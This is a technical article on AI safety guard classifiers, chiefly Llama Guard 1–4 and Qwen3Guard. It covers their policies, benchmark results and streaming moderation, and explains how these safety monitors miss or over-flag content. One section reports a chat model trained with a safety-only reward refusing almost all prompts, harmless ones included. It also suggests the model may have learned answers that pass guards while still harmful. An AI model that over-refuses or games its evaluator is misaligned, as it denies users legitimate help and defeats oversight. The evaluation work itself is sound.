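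Examples also make the input longer. OpenAI's taxonomy has eleven categories, so two to four examples for each adds 22 to 44 texts to every input.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on 20% of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. Its earlier training on Meta's categories helped it adapt to another policy, but the operator still needed labelled examples and a training run.

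Meta later tested the first Llama Guard on a policy further from the one it was trained on, using an eleven-category test set made for Llama Guard 2. Its F1 was 0.665, which Meta attributes to the categories the model had not been trained on. Part of the loss may come from the threshold, since the model still had an AUPRC of 0.854 and flagged only 2.7% of harmless items at a threshold of 0.5.

For Llama Guard 2, Meta tried to make the model depend more on the written policy. It used a larger model, Llama 2 70B, to rewrite the policy for an existing example so that the correct label flipped. The two versions have the same content but different rules, so the guard has to use the rules to label both correctly.

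Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of only 0.736 on BeaverTails, a dataset with a lower threshold for unsafe content than Meta's policy. Fine-tuning on BeaverTails raised the F1 to 0.852 but also raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Llama Guard can adapt to taxonomies close to its own, but Meta recommends fine-tuning it for a different standard of harm. Developers later built guards, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, specifically to follow whatever written policy they are given.

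### Llama Guard 2 and 3: a shared list of hazards

With Llama Guard 2, Meta also replaced its own taxonomy with one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta hoped a common standard would make guards from different developers easier to compare.

| Version | Year | Starting model | Categories | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B | 6 | – |
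| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3, 8B | 11 | MLCommons hazards |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 14 | Eight languages and tool use |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 2024 | Llama 3.2, 1B | 13 | Smaller size |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut to 12B | 14 | Several images per prompt |

The MLCommons list has 13 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Llama Guard 2 left out defamation and elections because a guard needs current facts to judge whether a claim is false. Llama Guard 3 covers both, but Meta still recommends more complex systems for products where these hazards matter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 adds a 14th category for abuse of a code interpreter, a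 tool that lets a chat model run programs.

According to the *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, Meta kept the English training data from the first Llama Guard and added human-written and synthetic conversations in other languages. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse. For the code interpreter, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another, which had no safety training, wrote programs that carried them out.

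Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.0% of the harmless English responses in Meta's test, half the rate of Llama Guard 2. The false positive rate also fell in German, Hindi, Italian and Thai, but it rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish. The rate fell for tool use too, but Llama Guard 3 still flagged 12.5% of harmless code interpreter examples and 17.4% of harmless search examples. An operator whose chat model uses tools should therefore expect a false positive rate above 4.0%.

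Each new version does better than the one before it on Meta's tests, but the tests also change between versions. The table gives the English results, and its last row comes from Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card.

| Test made for | F1, previous version | F1, new version | False positive rate, previous → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | .665 | .915 | 2.7% → 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | .877 | .939 | 8.1% → 4.0% |
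| Llama Guard 4 | .53 | .61 | 14% → 11% |

Llama Guard 3 scores 0.939 in one row and 0.53 in the next. Part of the drop may come from the scoring method, because the test for Llama Guard 4 weights every category equally, however rare. These scores are useful for ranking two versions on the same test, but not for measuring how much Llama Guard improved over time.

### Fitting Llama Guard 3 on a phone

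Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* is a smaller guard for the 13 MLCommons hazards, built on Llama 3.2 1B. At 2.8 gigabytes, it is still large for a phone, where memory is usually the limiting resource. Fedorov and colleagues therefore shrank the same Llama 3.2 model in four steps to make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which takes up 440 megabytes.

| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.8 GB |
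| Pruning | From 16 layers to 12, and narrower layers | 2.1 GB |
| Compressing the linear layers | From 16 bits per weight to 4 | 0.9 GB |
| Compressing the word embeddings | From 16 bits per weight to 4 | 0.5 GB |
| Cutting the output layer | From about 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least. To choose which layers to remove, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. A similarity close to 1 means the layer changes little, so the model can do without it. (The paper mistakenly calls for removing layers with low similarity.) Each layer also contains a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. The researchers ranked its 8,192 internal units by average squared output and kept the top 6,400.

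Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values. The weights therefore share a scale s in groups of 256, and each weight w becomes

s × clip(round(w / s), −8, 7), with s = max|w| / 7.5

where "clip" limits the rounded number to the range from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, s is 0.02, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04. Fedorov and colleagues applied this rounding to the linear layers during fine-tuning, so that the other weights could adjust to the errors it causes. The embeddings needed no such training, because simply rounding them had little effect on accuracy.

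The last step works only because a guard's output uses so few tokens. A chat model's output layer has a row of 2,048 weights for every token in the vocabulary, 262.6 million in all. Llama Guard needs only 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and an end marker. Keeping only those rows leaves 40,960 weights. Inan and colleagues had warned that someone could prompt the first version as a chat model to produce harmful text, and cutting the other rows also removes that risk.

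To recover lost accuracy, the researchers trained the small model to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The larger model is version 2 according to the paper's introduction but version 3 according to its method section. This distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

On a Motorola Razr phone without a special AI chip, the model took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, then generated at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict with one category is about five tokens long, so nearly all the wait can come from prefill, when the model processes the policy and the conversation. Fedorov and colleagues do not state the input length, and a long conversation would take longer.

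In English, the compressed model had an F1 of 0.904 and a false positive rate of 8.4%, slightly better than the ordinary 1B model (0.899 and 9.0%) but worse than the 8B model (0.939 and 4.0%). The paper claims that the compressed model equals or beats the ordinary 1B model in five of eight other languages, but by F1 its table shows only four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese). Compression raised the false positive rate in six of the eight languages, including French, where it went from 1.2% to 7.2%, and lowered it in none.

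### Llama Guard 4: text and images

*Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, Meta's first guard for images, checks prompts that combine text with an image, and the text responses to them. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, handles the tasks of both this model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and accepts several images at once.

Llama Guard 4 takes its 12 billion parameters from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared expert, a network that processes every token, and sixteen other experts that a router chooses among for each token. Meta kept the shared expert, removed the router and the other sixteen experts, and did no further pre-training. It then fine-tuned the model on the data for both earlier guards, plus new multi-image and multilingual examples. About a quarter of the fine-tuning data contained images.

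In Meta's tests, the new model caught 61% of violations in prompts with several images, 20 percentage points more than the older vision guard, which processed only the last image. It caught 41% in prompts with a single image. Its F1 score on non-English text was the same as Llama Guard 3's.

In some of Meta's internal tests, using Llama Guard to check the user's prompt reduced violations more than using it to check the chat model's response, but it also led to more refusals overall. A chat model can often answer a harmful prompt safely, but it can't do so if the guard blocks the prompt.

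Llama Guard 4 appears to be the newest version. In August 2026, Meta's developer documentation listed no successor, although it covered the newer Muse family of chat models.

### Why Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests both versions on public English test sets and on Think, a new test set from the Qwen Team. Think contains reasoning models' responses and the reasoning they wrote beforehand, and people labelled it by hand. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

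| Test set | Prompts, version 3 (8B) | Prompts, version 4 (12B) | Responses, version 3 (8B) | Responses, version 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 53.8 | 51.3 | – | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.5 | 73.5 | – | – |
| Aegis | 71.5 | 67.8 | – | – |
| Aegis 2.0 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.0 | – | – |
| HarmBench | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.4 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
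| SafeRLHF | – | – | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| BeaverTails | – | – | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| XSTest | – | – | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Think | – | – | 72.0 | 59.3 |
| **Average** | **79.4** | **75.9** | **70.7** | **67.5** |

The older, smaller model does better on every set except BeaverTails. On responses, half of the difference comes from Think, without which the averages would be 70.5 and 68.9.

The Qwen Team was presenting a competing guard, so it had an interest in Meta's models scoring low. That is a reason to be cautious about how far they trail Qwen3Guard, but it hardly explains why one Meta model beats the other.

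A change of categories does not explain the result either. Both versions use the same 14 categories with the same definitions, except that Llama Guard 4 applies the code interpreter category only to text.

A better explanation for both versions' low scores is that Meta's policy doesn't match the labels of the test sets. Meta gives this mismatch as its reason for not comparing Llama Guard 4 with competitors. Llama Guard 2's score on BeaverTails also jumped after fine-tuning, which supports this explanation. Further support comes from da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who used categories derived from the MLCommons hazards and chose Llama Guard 3 as their teacher because it had the highest macro-F1 of the guards they tried.

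The mismatch could also explain part of the gap between the versions, if Llama Guard 4 follows Meta's policy more closely and so its verdicts match other people's labels less often. Its higher score on Meta's own English test would fit this. But policy differences probably don't explain the drop on SimpleSafetyTests, because almost any policy would forbid its 100 prompts. F1 on that set depends only on recall, so the scores of 99.5 and 98.0 mean that Llama Guard 3 missed one prompt and Llama Guard 4 missed four. By the same calculation, recall on the HarmBench prompts falls from about 98% to 95%. These small differences suggest that Llama Guard 4 is also slightly worse at recognising obvious harm in text.

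Training on images might have caused this, since the model had to learn a second task. It is at least as plausible that the cause was removing sixteen experts from each mixture-of-experts layer without any pre-training afterwards to repair the damage. Meta has published no text-only version of Llama Guard 4 and no test that separates the two explanations, so the cause is unclear from the sources. On these results, Llama Guard 3 looks like the better choice for an operator who checks only text, and it also has a third fewer parameters. Llama Guard 4 makes sense mainly for products that accept images.

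## Qwen3Guard-Gen: a third label for disputed content

Other guards' policies, like Llama Guard's, fit some test sets badly. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, guards and test sets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so a guard with only two labels will be too strict for some operators and too permissive for others. The Qwen Team therefore added a third label, "controversial", which each operator can treat as safe or unsafe.

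Qwen3Guard comes in two forms, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a generative guard model that classifies a complete prompt or response, while Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies a response as the chat model generates it.

### Why test sets and guards disagree

WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4% on the prompts in Aegis but only 72.1% on OpenAI Moderation, where it flags many texts labeled harmless. Llama Guard 3 scores higher on OpenAI Moderation than on Aegis. WildGuard may do well on Aegis partly because Rao and colleagues included prompts from the source collection for the Aegis training set in its training data.

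The Qwen Team found that test sets differ more in their labels for prompts than for responses, and suggests that this is because their creators have different attitudes to risk. Some take a "trust-but-verify" approach and let a borderline prompt through, assuming the chat model will answer it safely. Others take a "prevent-at-source" approach and block the prompt before the chat model sees it, even if the answer might have been harmless.

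People also disagree when they apply the same policy. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in WildGuardTest and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for harm in prompts and 0.50 for harm in responses. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined 50 responses from BeaverTails on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels, and considered 42% of them controversial. In one type of case, a user states a prejudiced opinion and the chat model changes the subject without correcting it, which a strict reader would object to but a lenient one would not.

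Each item in a test set still needs one label. In the trial round for ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues counted a prompt as toxic only if at least three of four annotators agreed, so a prompt that split them evenly was labeled non-toxic. A guard that flags such prompts loses precision on ToxicChat.

In *AEGIS*, the Nvidia paper that introduced the Aegis test set, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) let annotators mark ambiguous items as "Needs Caution". The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard: a defensive one trained to treat these items as unsafe and a permissive one trained to treat them as safe.

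| Version | F1, Aegis | F1, OpenAI Moderation | AUPRC, Aegis | AUPRC, OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | .85 | .68 | .941 | .844 |
| Permissive | .76 | .77 | .941 | .847 |

Each version has the higher F1 on one test set, but their AUPRC scores are nearly equal. So they probably rank texts in much the same order and differ mainly in the threshold they use to separate safe from unsafe. Nvidia's follow-up, *Aegis2.0* (2025), kept the ambiguous label but counted it as safe in all its experiments.

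### One guard with two modes

Qwen3Guard-Gen supports a strict mode and a loose mode with a single model. Operators treat content labeled "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Their software applies the mode after the guard outputs its label, so they can switch modes without retraining the guard or running it again.

The guard's input contains a definition of each label, a list of harm categories and the conversation. A prompt is controversial if it contains nothing explicitly prohibited but its intent, context or likely answers could lead to unsafe content. A response is controversial if it could become risky or offensive depending on the context or audience.

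Qwen3Guard-Gen uses nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. The template names the categories but, unlike Llama Guard's input, doesn't describe them, so the guard has to rely on what it learned in training. The Qwen Team reports no test with other categories.

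For a prompt, the guard outputs one line with the label and one with the categories. For a response, it adds a third line that records whether the chat model refused. In the example on Qwen's model card, a question about how to make a bomb is labeled unsafe in the category "Violent", and a refusal to answer is labeled safe, with "Yes" on the refusal line. The 8B model detects refusals about as well as WildGuard, with an F1 of 92.6% on XSTest and 90.0% on WildGuardTest.

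### The training data

The Qwen Team fine-tuned its general-purpose Qwen3 models on 1.19 million labelled examples, about 85 times as many as Meta collected for the first Llama Guard. Prompts make up 41% and responses 59%. Chinese is the most common language, at 27%, followed by English at 22%. Much of the rest was machine-translated into 15 other languages, and the guard's claimed support for 119 languages depends on the language abilities the Qwen3 models had before fine-tuning.

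The researchers divided their policy into narrow topics, collected a few example prompts for each, and had language models write more. They also created pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to associate the word "make" with danger. They generated unsafe responses with base models, which have had no safety training and rarely refuse. They collected the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 because operators may want to check that text too.

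Several Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote, so the guard learned mostly from other Qwen models' labels. On a small human-labelled set, the votes reached an F1 above 0.9.

### How the Qwen Team made the controversial labels

Few examples in the original data had the label "controversial", so the researchers produced more from disagreements between models:

1. They split the training data into two halves, A and B.
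2. On half A they trained a strict model and a permissive one, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled half B. If they disagreed about an example, it became controversial.
4. The researchers then swapped the halves, so that models trained on B labelled A.

Splitting the data prevents the models from simply repeating labels that they memorised in training.

The report contradicts itself about the second step. It first states that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, as one would expect, because classifiers tend to predict the label most common in their training data. It then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples. The report probably swaps the two models by mistake, but the rest of the procedure works either way.

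A simplified calculation shows what the disagreements measure. Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe under the original labels. An ideal classifier trained on the original data learns the odds p / (1 − p). If the researchers multiply the number of safe examples by r, it learns

odds = p / (r × (1 − p))

The classifier flags the text if these odds are above 1, which happens when p is above r / (1 + r). A permissive model with r = 2 flags texts with p above 2/3, and a strict model with r = 1/2 flags texts with p above 1/3. They disagree about every text in between. (These ratios are only an illustration. The Qwen Team tuned its own on a validation set and did not publish them.)

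In this idealised case, a controversial text is one with a middling score. An operator could get the same two modes from a two-label guard by switching its threshold between 1/3 and 2/3. In practice, fine-tuned guards often give scores so close to 0 or 1 that a threshold is hard to set. A third label might then be more practical, but the Qwen Team did not compare it with a movable threshold.

Two models can also label a text differently because it is badly written or unlike anything in their training data, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about the content. Zhang and colleagues, whom the Qwen Team credits with the idea of a controversial label, relied on human judgement instead. For every disputed response, an annotator wrote a strict rule that would forbid it and a loose rule that would allow it, and ShieldLM learned to follow whichever rule was in its input.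 This gives each label a stated reason but takes far more human work, and the ShieldLM dataset has only about 14,000 examples.

Finally, the Qwen Team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in the labels. This distillation raised the 4B guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the task and mode.

### Results in one fixed mode

The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for the 8B model on English prompts, compared with 87.0% for the best competitor, the multilingual guard PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. But the 90.0% average takes the better mode's score on each test set. The table shows both modes separately.

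| Test set (prompts) | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **87.0** |

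Qwen3Guard-Gen has a slightly lower average score than PolyGuard in either mode. The difference is too small to show that PolyGuard is better, but it removes the three-point lead that the Qwen Team reports.

The comparison is uneven because Qwen3Guard-Gen gets the better of its modes on each test set, while the other guards had to use one setting throughout. WildGuard, for example, might also score higher on OpenAI Moderation with a higher threshold. Choosing a mode for each set would be reasonable if every set represented a different operator who knew which mode suited its policy, but the other guards would still lack that choice.

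The same calculation for all three sizes shows that the choice of mode matters much less for responses.

| Size | Prompts: strict | Prompts: loose | Prompts: better mode per set | Responses: strict | Responses: loose | Responses: better mode per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| 4B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| 8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

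(The report gives two figures for the 4B model on WildGuardTest prompts in strict mode, 85.6 and 88.4. With the higher one, its strict average would be 86.0.)

On responses, the 8B model in strict mode scores 0.3 points below the figure that uses the better mode for each set. It clearly outperforms WildGuard, the best competitor at 79.9%, and PolyGuard, at 74.0%. Size makes little difference. The 0.6B model is within two points of the 8B model on both tasks in strict mode, and it scores higher than Llama Guard 3, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

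The Qwen Team also trained a 4B model without the third label. On ToxicChat it had an F1 of 71.1%, compared with 66.2% in strict mode and 80.9% in loose mode for the version with the label. Averaged over the seven sets of prompts, however, the model without the label scored 85.8%, slightly above the other version's 85.6% in strict mode and 85.1% in loose mode. The third label therefore did not make the guard better at recognising harmful prompts in general, and helps only if the operator picks the right mode. On responses, though, strict mode raised the average from 82.2% to 83.1%, mostly because of a large gain on the Think test set.

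### How an operator could choose

The two modes' similar averages on prompts depend heavily on which test sets are included. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so strict mode can't do worse than loose mode on either. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8B model on five prompt sets that didn't include these two or Aegis, and found averages of 79.7% in strict mode and 84.0% in loose mode.

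ToxicChat is probably the best guide for ordinary English chat traffic, because real users wrote its prompts and most are harmless. Loose mode scores 14 points higher than strict mode on it. An operator who wants to stop every doubtful request, for instance in a product for children, would still prefer strict mode and accept more false alarms.

Loose mode is much riskier in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the 8B model has an average F1 of 85.0% in strict mode. The Qwen Team doesn't report an average for loose mode, but its figures for individual languages imply about 49%. Switching from strict to loose mode lowers F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. The guard apparently labels much of the toxic content controversial, which loose mode would let through.

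The Chinese results need similar care. The 8B model's reported average on Chinese prompts is 85.1%, compared with PolyGuard's 68.4%, but this average includes a private test set on politically sensitive topics that the Qwen Team built. On that set, Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 88.6% in strict mode and PolyGuard scores 48.3%. On the other two sets, both translated from English, Qwen3Guard-Gen averages 78.0% in strict mode and 81.8% in loose mode, and PolyGuard averages 78.5%.

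An operator can also combine the modes. Using loose mode for prompts and strict mode for responses would follow the trust-but-verify approach, letting borderline questions reach the chat model but blocking borderline answers. Since the guard also names a category, the operator's software could block controversial sexual content and allow controversial political content, which is useful because companies' policies are rarely stricter or looser in every category. The Qwen Team did not test either arrangement, so an operator would need to try them on a labelled sample of its own traffic.

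A guard could also measure severity more finely. Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. They trained it on scores from a larger model that followed a written severity scale, so the scores contain information that safe and unsafe labels lack.

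Ding and colleagues compared the guards on their own test set, in which people had sorted 2,000 prompts into five levels of severity, and chose a threshold for each guard under each policy. FlexGuard's F1 on prompts fell from 84.0% under the strict policy to 78.3% under the loose one, while the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen's fell from 83.0% to 67.1%. They conclude that moving a threshold does not adapt an ordinary guard well enough to different policies.

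The fall is partly due to the test's design. Half the prompts count as unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 drops when violations are rarer. For this reason alone, a guard with a constant recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% would see its F1 fall from 83% to about 71%. FlexGuard's smaller decline on the same prompts is still some evidence that training on severity helps.

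### Using the guard to train a chat model

Qwen's release post recommends Qwen3Guard-Gen for labelling and filtering datasets, and for supplying a reward in reinforcement learning, where a chat model writes several answers to a prompt, another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen Team tried this with Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and used the 4B guard to score its answers.

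The first reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. A controversial answer therefore earned nothing. The second, hybrid reward added a score h for helpfulness from another model, WorldPM:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the chat model refuses
- h in all other cases

Under the hybrid reward, a refusal usually scores better than an unsafe answer, and a safe and useful answer scores better than a refusal.

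The training prompts were harmful requests, some direct and some written as jailbreaks. The researchers discarded prompts whose eight sample answers were all safe or all unsafe, because identical rewards give the chat model nothing to learn from. They then tested the trained model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid crediting answers that only fool Qwen3Guard, they used WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B to judge safety. The table gives the results for direct answers, in percent.

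| Training of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

When trained only for safety, the chat model learned to refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 130 of the 210 harmless ones. The guard's label alone is a poor reward because a refusal always counts as safe.

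The hybrid reward made the chat model's answers much safer and brought refusals below their original rate. The model learned to answer part of a request and leave out the harmful details. In the report's example, a user asks how to make a fatal fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invents a mechanism for the staircase, while the retrained one advises on the characters' motives and misleading clues.

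This training lowered some of the chat model's scores when the model reasoned before answering. Its score fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and from 65.6% to 63.5% on a mathematics competition. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

The relative gap between the two safety judges also grew. Before training, Qwen3-235B found about 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard did (52.5% and 35.3%). After training with the hybrid reward, it found seven times as many (13.5% and 1.9%). The chat model may have learned to write answers that guard models in general tend to pass, including some that are still harmful. Or the remaining cases may be borderline, and Qwen3-235B may be stricter about them. The Qwen Team didn't have people check these answers, so the true rate of unsafe answers could be closer to either figure.

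## Qwen3Guard-Stream: judging a response token by token

If a guard can only check finished responses, the operator of a live chat service must either delay each answer or show it unchecked. A 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens per second would keep the user waiting ten seconds. If the operator instead shows the text as it arrives, the user may read a harmful passage in the second sentence long before the guard starts checking. The chat model also finishes writing a harmful answer that the operator will throw away.

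Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token of a response as it arrives, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway. It uses the same three labels and the same strict and loose modes as Qwen3Guard-Gen, and comes in the same sizes.

### Two pairs of heads on one backbone

The Qwen Team attached classification heads to the last layer of its Qwen3 models. Because Qwen3 is a decoder, a token's hidden state h, the list of numbers the last layer produces for it, reflects all the text up to that token. A head that takes h as input therefore classifies the whole response so far. Later text doesn't change h, so the guard needs to process each token only once.

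One pair of heads judges prompts and another judges responses. In each pair, one head gives the probabilities of the three labels and the other gives those of the harm categories. For a response token, the calculation is

x = LayerNorm(W_pre h)

p(label) = softmax(W_risk x)

p(category) = softmax(W_cat x)

where each W is a matrix of learned weights and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The prompt heads work the same way with their own weights.

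The operator's software sends the user's prompt to the chat model and the guard at the same time. The guard judges the prompt once, at the marker that ends the user's turn. The software can then either end the conversation or forward each response token to the guard as the chat model produces it.

Judging every token gives the guard many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 39% of 500-token responses would contain at least one false flag. In its tests, the Qwen Team therefore counts a response as flagged only when the guard flags two tokens in a row. Under the same assumption, about 0.05% of harmless responses would contain two consecutive false flags. The real benefit is smaller, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and errors tend to cluster. The sample code on Qwen's model card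 prints a label for every token without applying this rule, so operators have to add it themselves.

### How the Qwen Team labelled single tokens

The training data had labels for whole responses only, and human annotators often disagree about the exact token at which a response becomes harmful. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team describes an automatic method for finding that token in each unsafe or controversial response:

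1. Cut the response after a given token, which leaves a prefix.
2. Have several language models continue the prefix, many times in all.
3. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge each completed response. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
4. Have a second model, Qwen3-235B, judge the prefix alone, without guessing what comes next.
5. Find the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and all earlier tokens get the label "safe".

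The check in step 4 is necessary because the continuations depend on the user's request as well as on the prefix. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the models readily comply, most continuations of the word "The" may be harmful. Without the second model, "The" would count as the start of the harm. The Qwen Team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in pilot experiments, but the team does not publish the level of agreement.

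Step 5 can also label harmless text "unsafe". One response in the report answers a question about self-poisoning with carbon monoxide. The harm starts in the second sentence, so every token of the fourth, which recommends good ventilation, would count as unsafe. This makes sense if the label describes the response so far, since good advice at the end doesn't undo the harm.

The method takes a lot of computation. The Qwen Team doesn't state how many continuations it used, but with ten per prefix, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations and as many verdicts. The labels also inherit any errors that Qwen3Guard-Gen makes.

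Training minimises cross-entropy for the label and the category, averaged over all tokens of the response. The category counts only where the correct label is unsafe or controversial. A guard that changes its label ten tokens late in a 300-token response gets only a thirtieth of the tokens wrong, so averaging makes the penalty for a short delay small.

### Accuracy compared with Qwen3Guard-Gen

The Qwen Team reports that streaming lowers the average F1 score by about two points. Its averages use the better mode for each test set, which favours both forms of the guard. The table gives averages for strict mode alone on the same English test sets.

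| Size | Prompts: Gen | Prompts: Stream | Responses: Gen | Responses: Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 84.7 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| 4B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 8B | 86.2 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 80.9 |

In this mode, the entire loss is on responses. This is expected because Qwen3Guard-Stream reads the whole prompt before judging it, but has to start judging a response at its first token.

The 8B model's score drops most on SafeRLHF (from 70.5% to 64.6%) and XSTest (from 92.1% to 87.5%). When a harmless response in XSTest uses alarming words, Qwen3Guard-Gen can judge the complete response, while a streaming guard may stop it partway through. The drop is only 0.4 points on Think, the test set with written reasoning.

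The 4B model does slightly better than the 8B model on English responses, so the larger one is hard to justify for a service in English. The smallest model is a poor choice for many other languages. On the multilingual prompts of RTP-LX, its average F1 is 64.4%, about ten points below the generative version's 74.8%, while the 8B model loses only 2.3 points.

### How soon the guard reacts

To test the guard's timing, the Qwen Team had annotators mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each response and discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed. In about 86% of the remaining 813 responses, the guard first flagged a problem in the marked sentence.

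*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. A guard that flagged every response at once would therefore score 91%, and the test would not penalise it for false alarms, since all 813 responses are harmful. The 86% mainly shows that the guard recognises most of these responses as harmful, and is weak evidence of whether it can find where harm begins.

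Kavumba and colleagues ran the 8B model in strict mode on the same responses. It flagged 89.9% of them by the end of the marked sentence, flagged 2.2% later, and never flagged the other 7.9%. The 89.9% includes flags raised before the marked sentence, which the Qwen Team's 86% excludes. The Qwen Team does not specify which model and mode it tested, but if they were the same, the model flagged about 4% of all responses too early. A flag can come too early only in the 9% of responses where the harm starts after the first sentence, so the model would have flagged roughly four in ten of those too early.

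Detection is slower when the text includes a model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly than an answer. On 569 samples with both reasoning and an answer, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens 66.8% of the time. The Qwen Team's chart plots the delay after the harm begins, though its wording could mean the first 128 tokens of the text. A delay of 128 tokens is about 100 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. The delay matters less if the operator hides the reasoning from users.

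### Going back instead of stopping

When the guard flags a response, an operator can have it corrected instead of cutting it off. The Qwen Team connected the guard to CARE, an existing framework that deletes the flagged passage, has the chat model reflect on the problem, and lets it try again. New text passes through a 40-token buffer so that CARE can delete it before the user sees it.

With CARE and up to five retries, the share of Qwen3-4B's direct answers that Qwen3-235B judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Retraining the same chat model with the hybrid reward reached 86.5%, so CARE did nearly as well without changing the model. When the chat model reasoned first, however, 72.0% of its answers were safe with CARE, compared with 83.4% after retraining. The retries made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens with direct answers and 101 with reasoning, or about 1.4 and 2 seconds at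 50 tokens per second.

### The cost of rechecking

An operator could also moderate a stream with an ordinary guard by running it again and again on the growing response. The Qwen Team simulated this with Qwen3Guard-Gen, resubmitting the whole response after every 32 new tokens. A response of 1,024 tokens needs 32 checks, on texts of 32, 64, 96 and finally 1,024 tokens. The total is

32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 32 × 528 = 16,896 tokens

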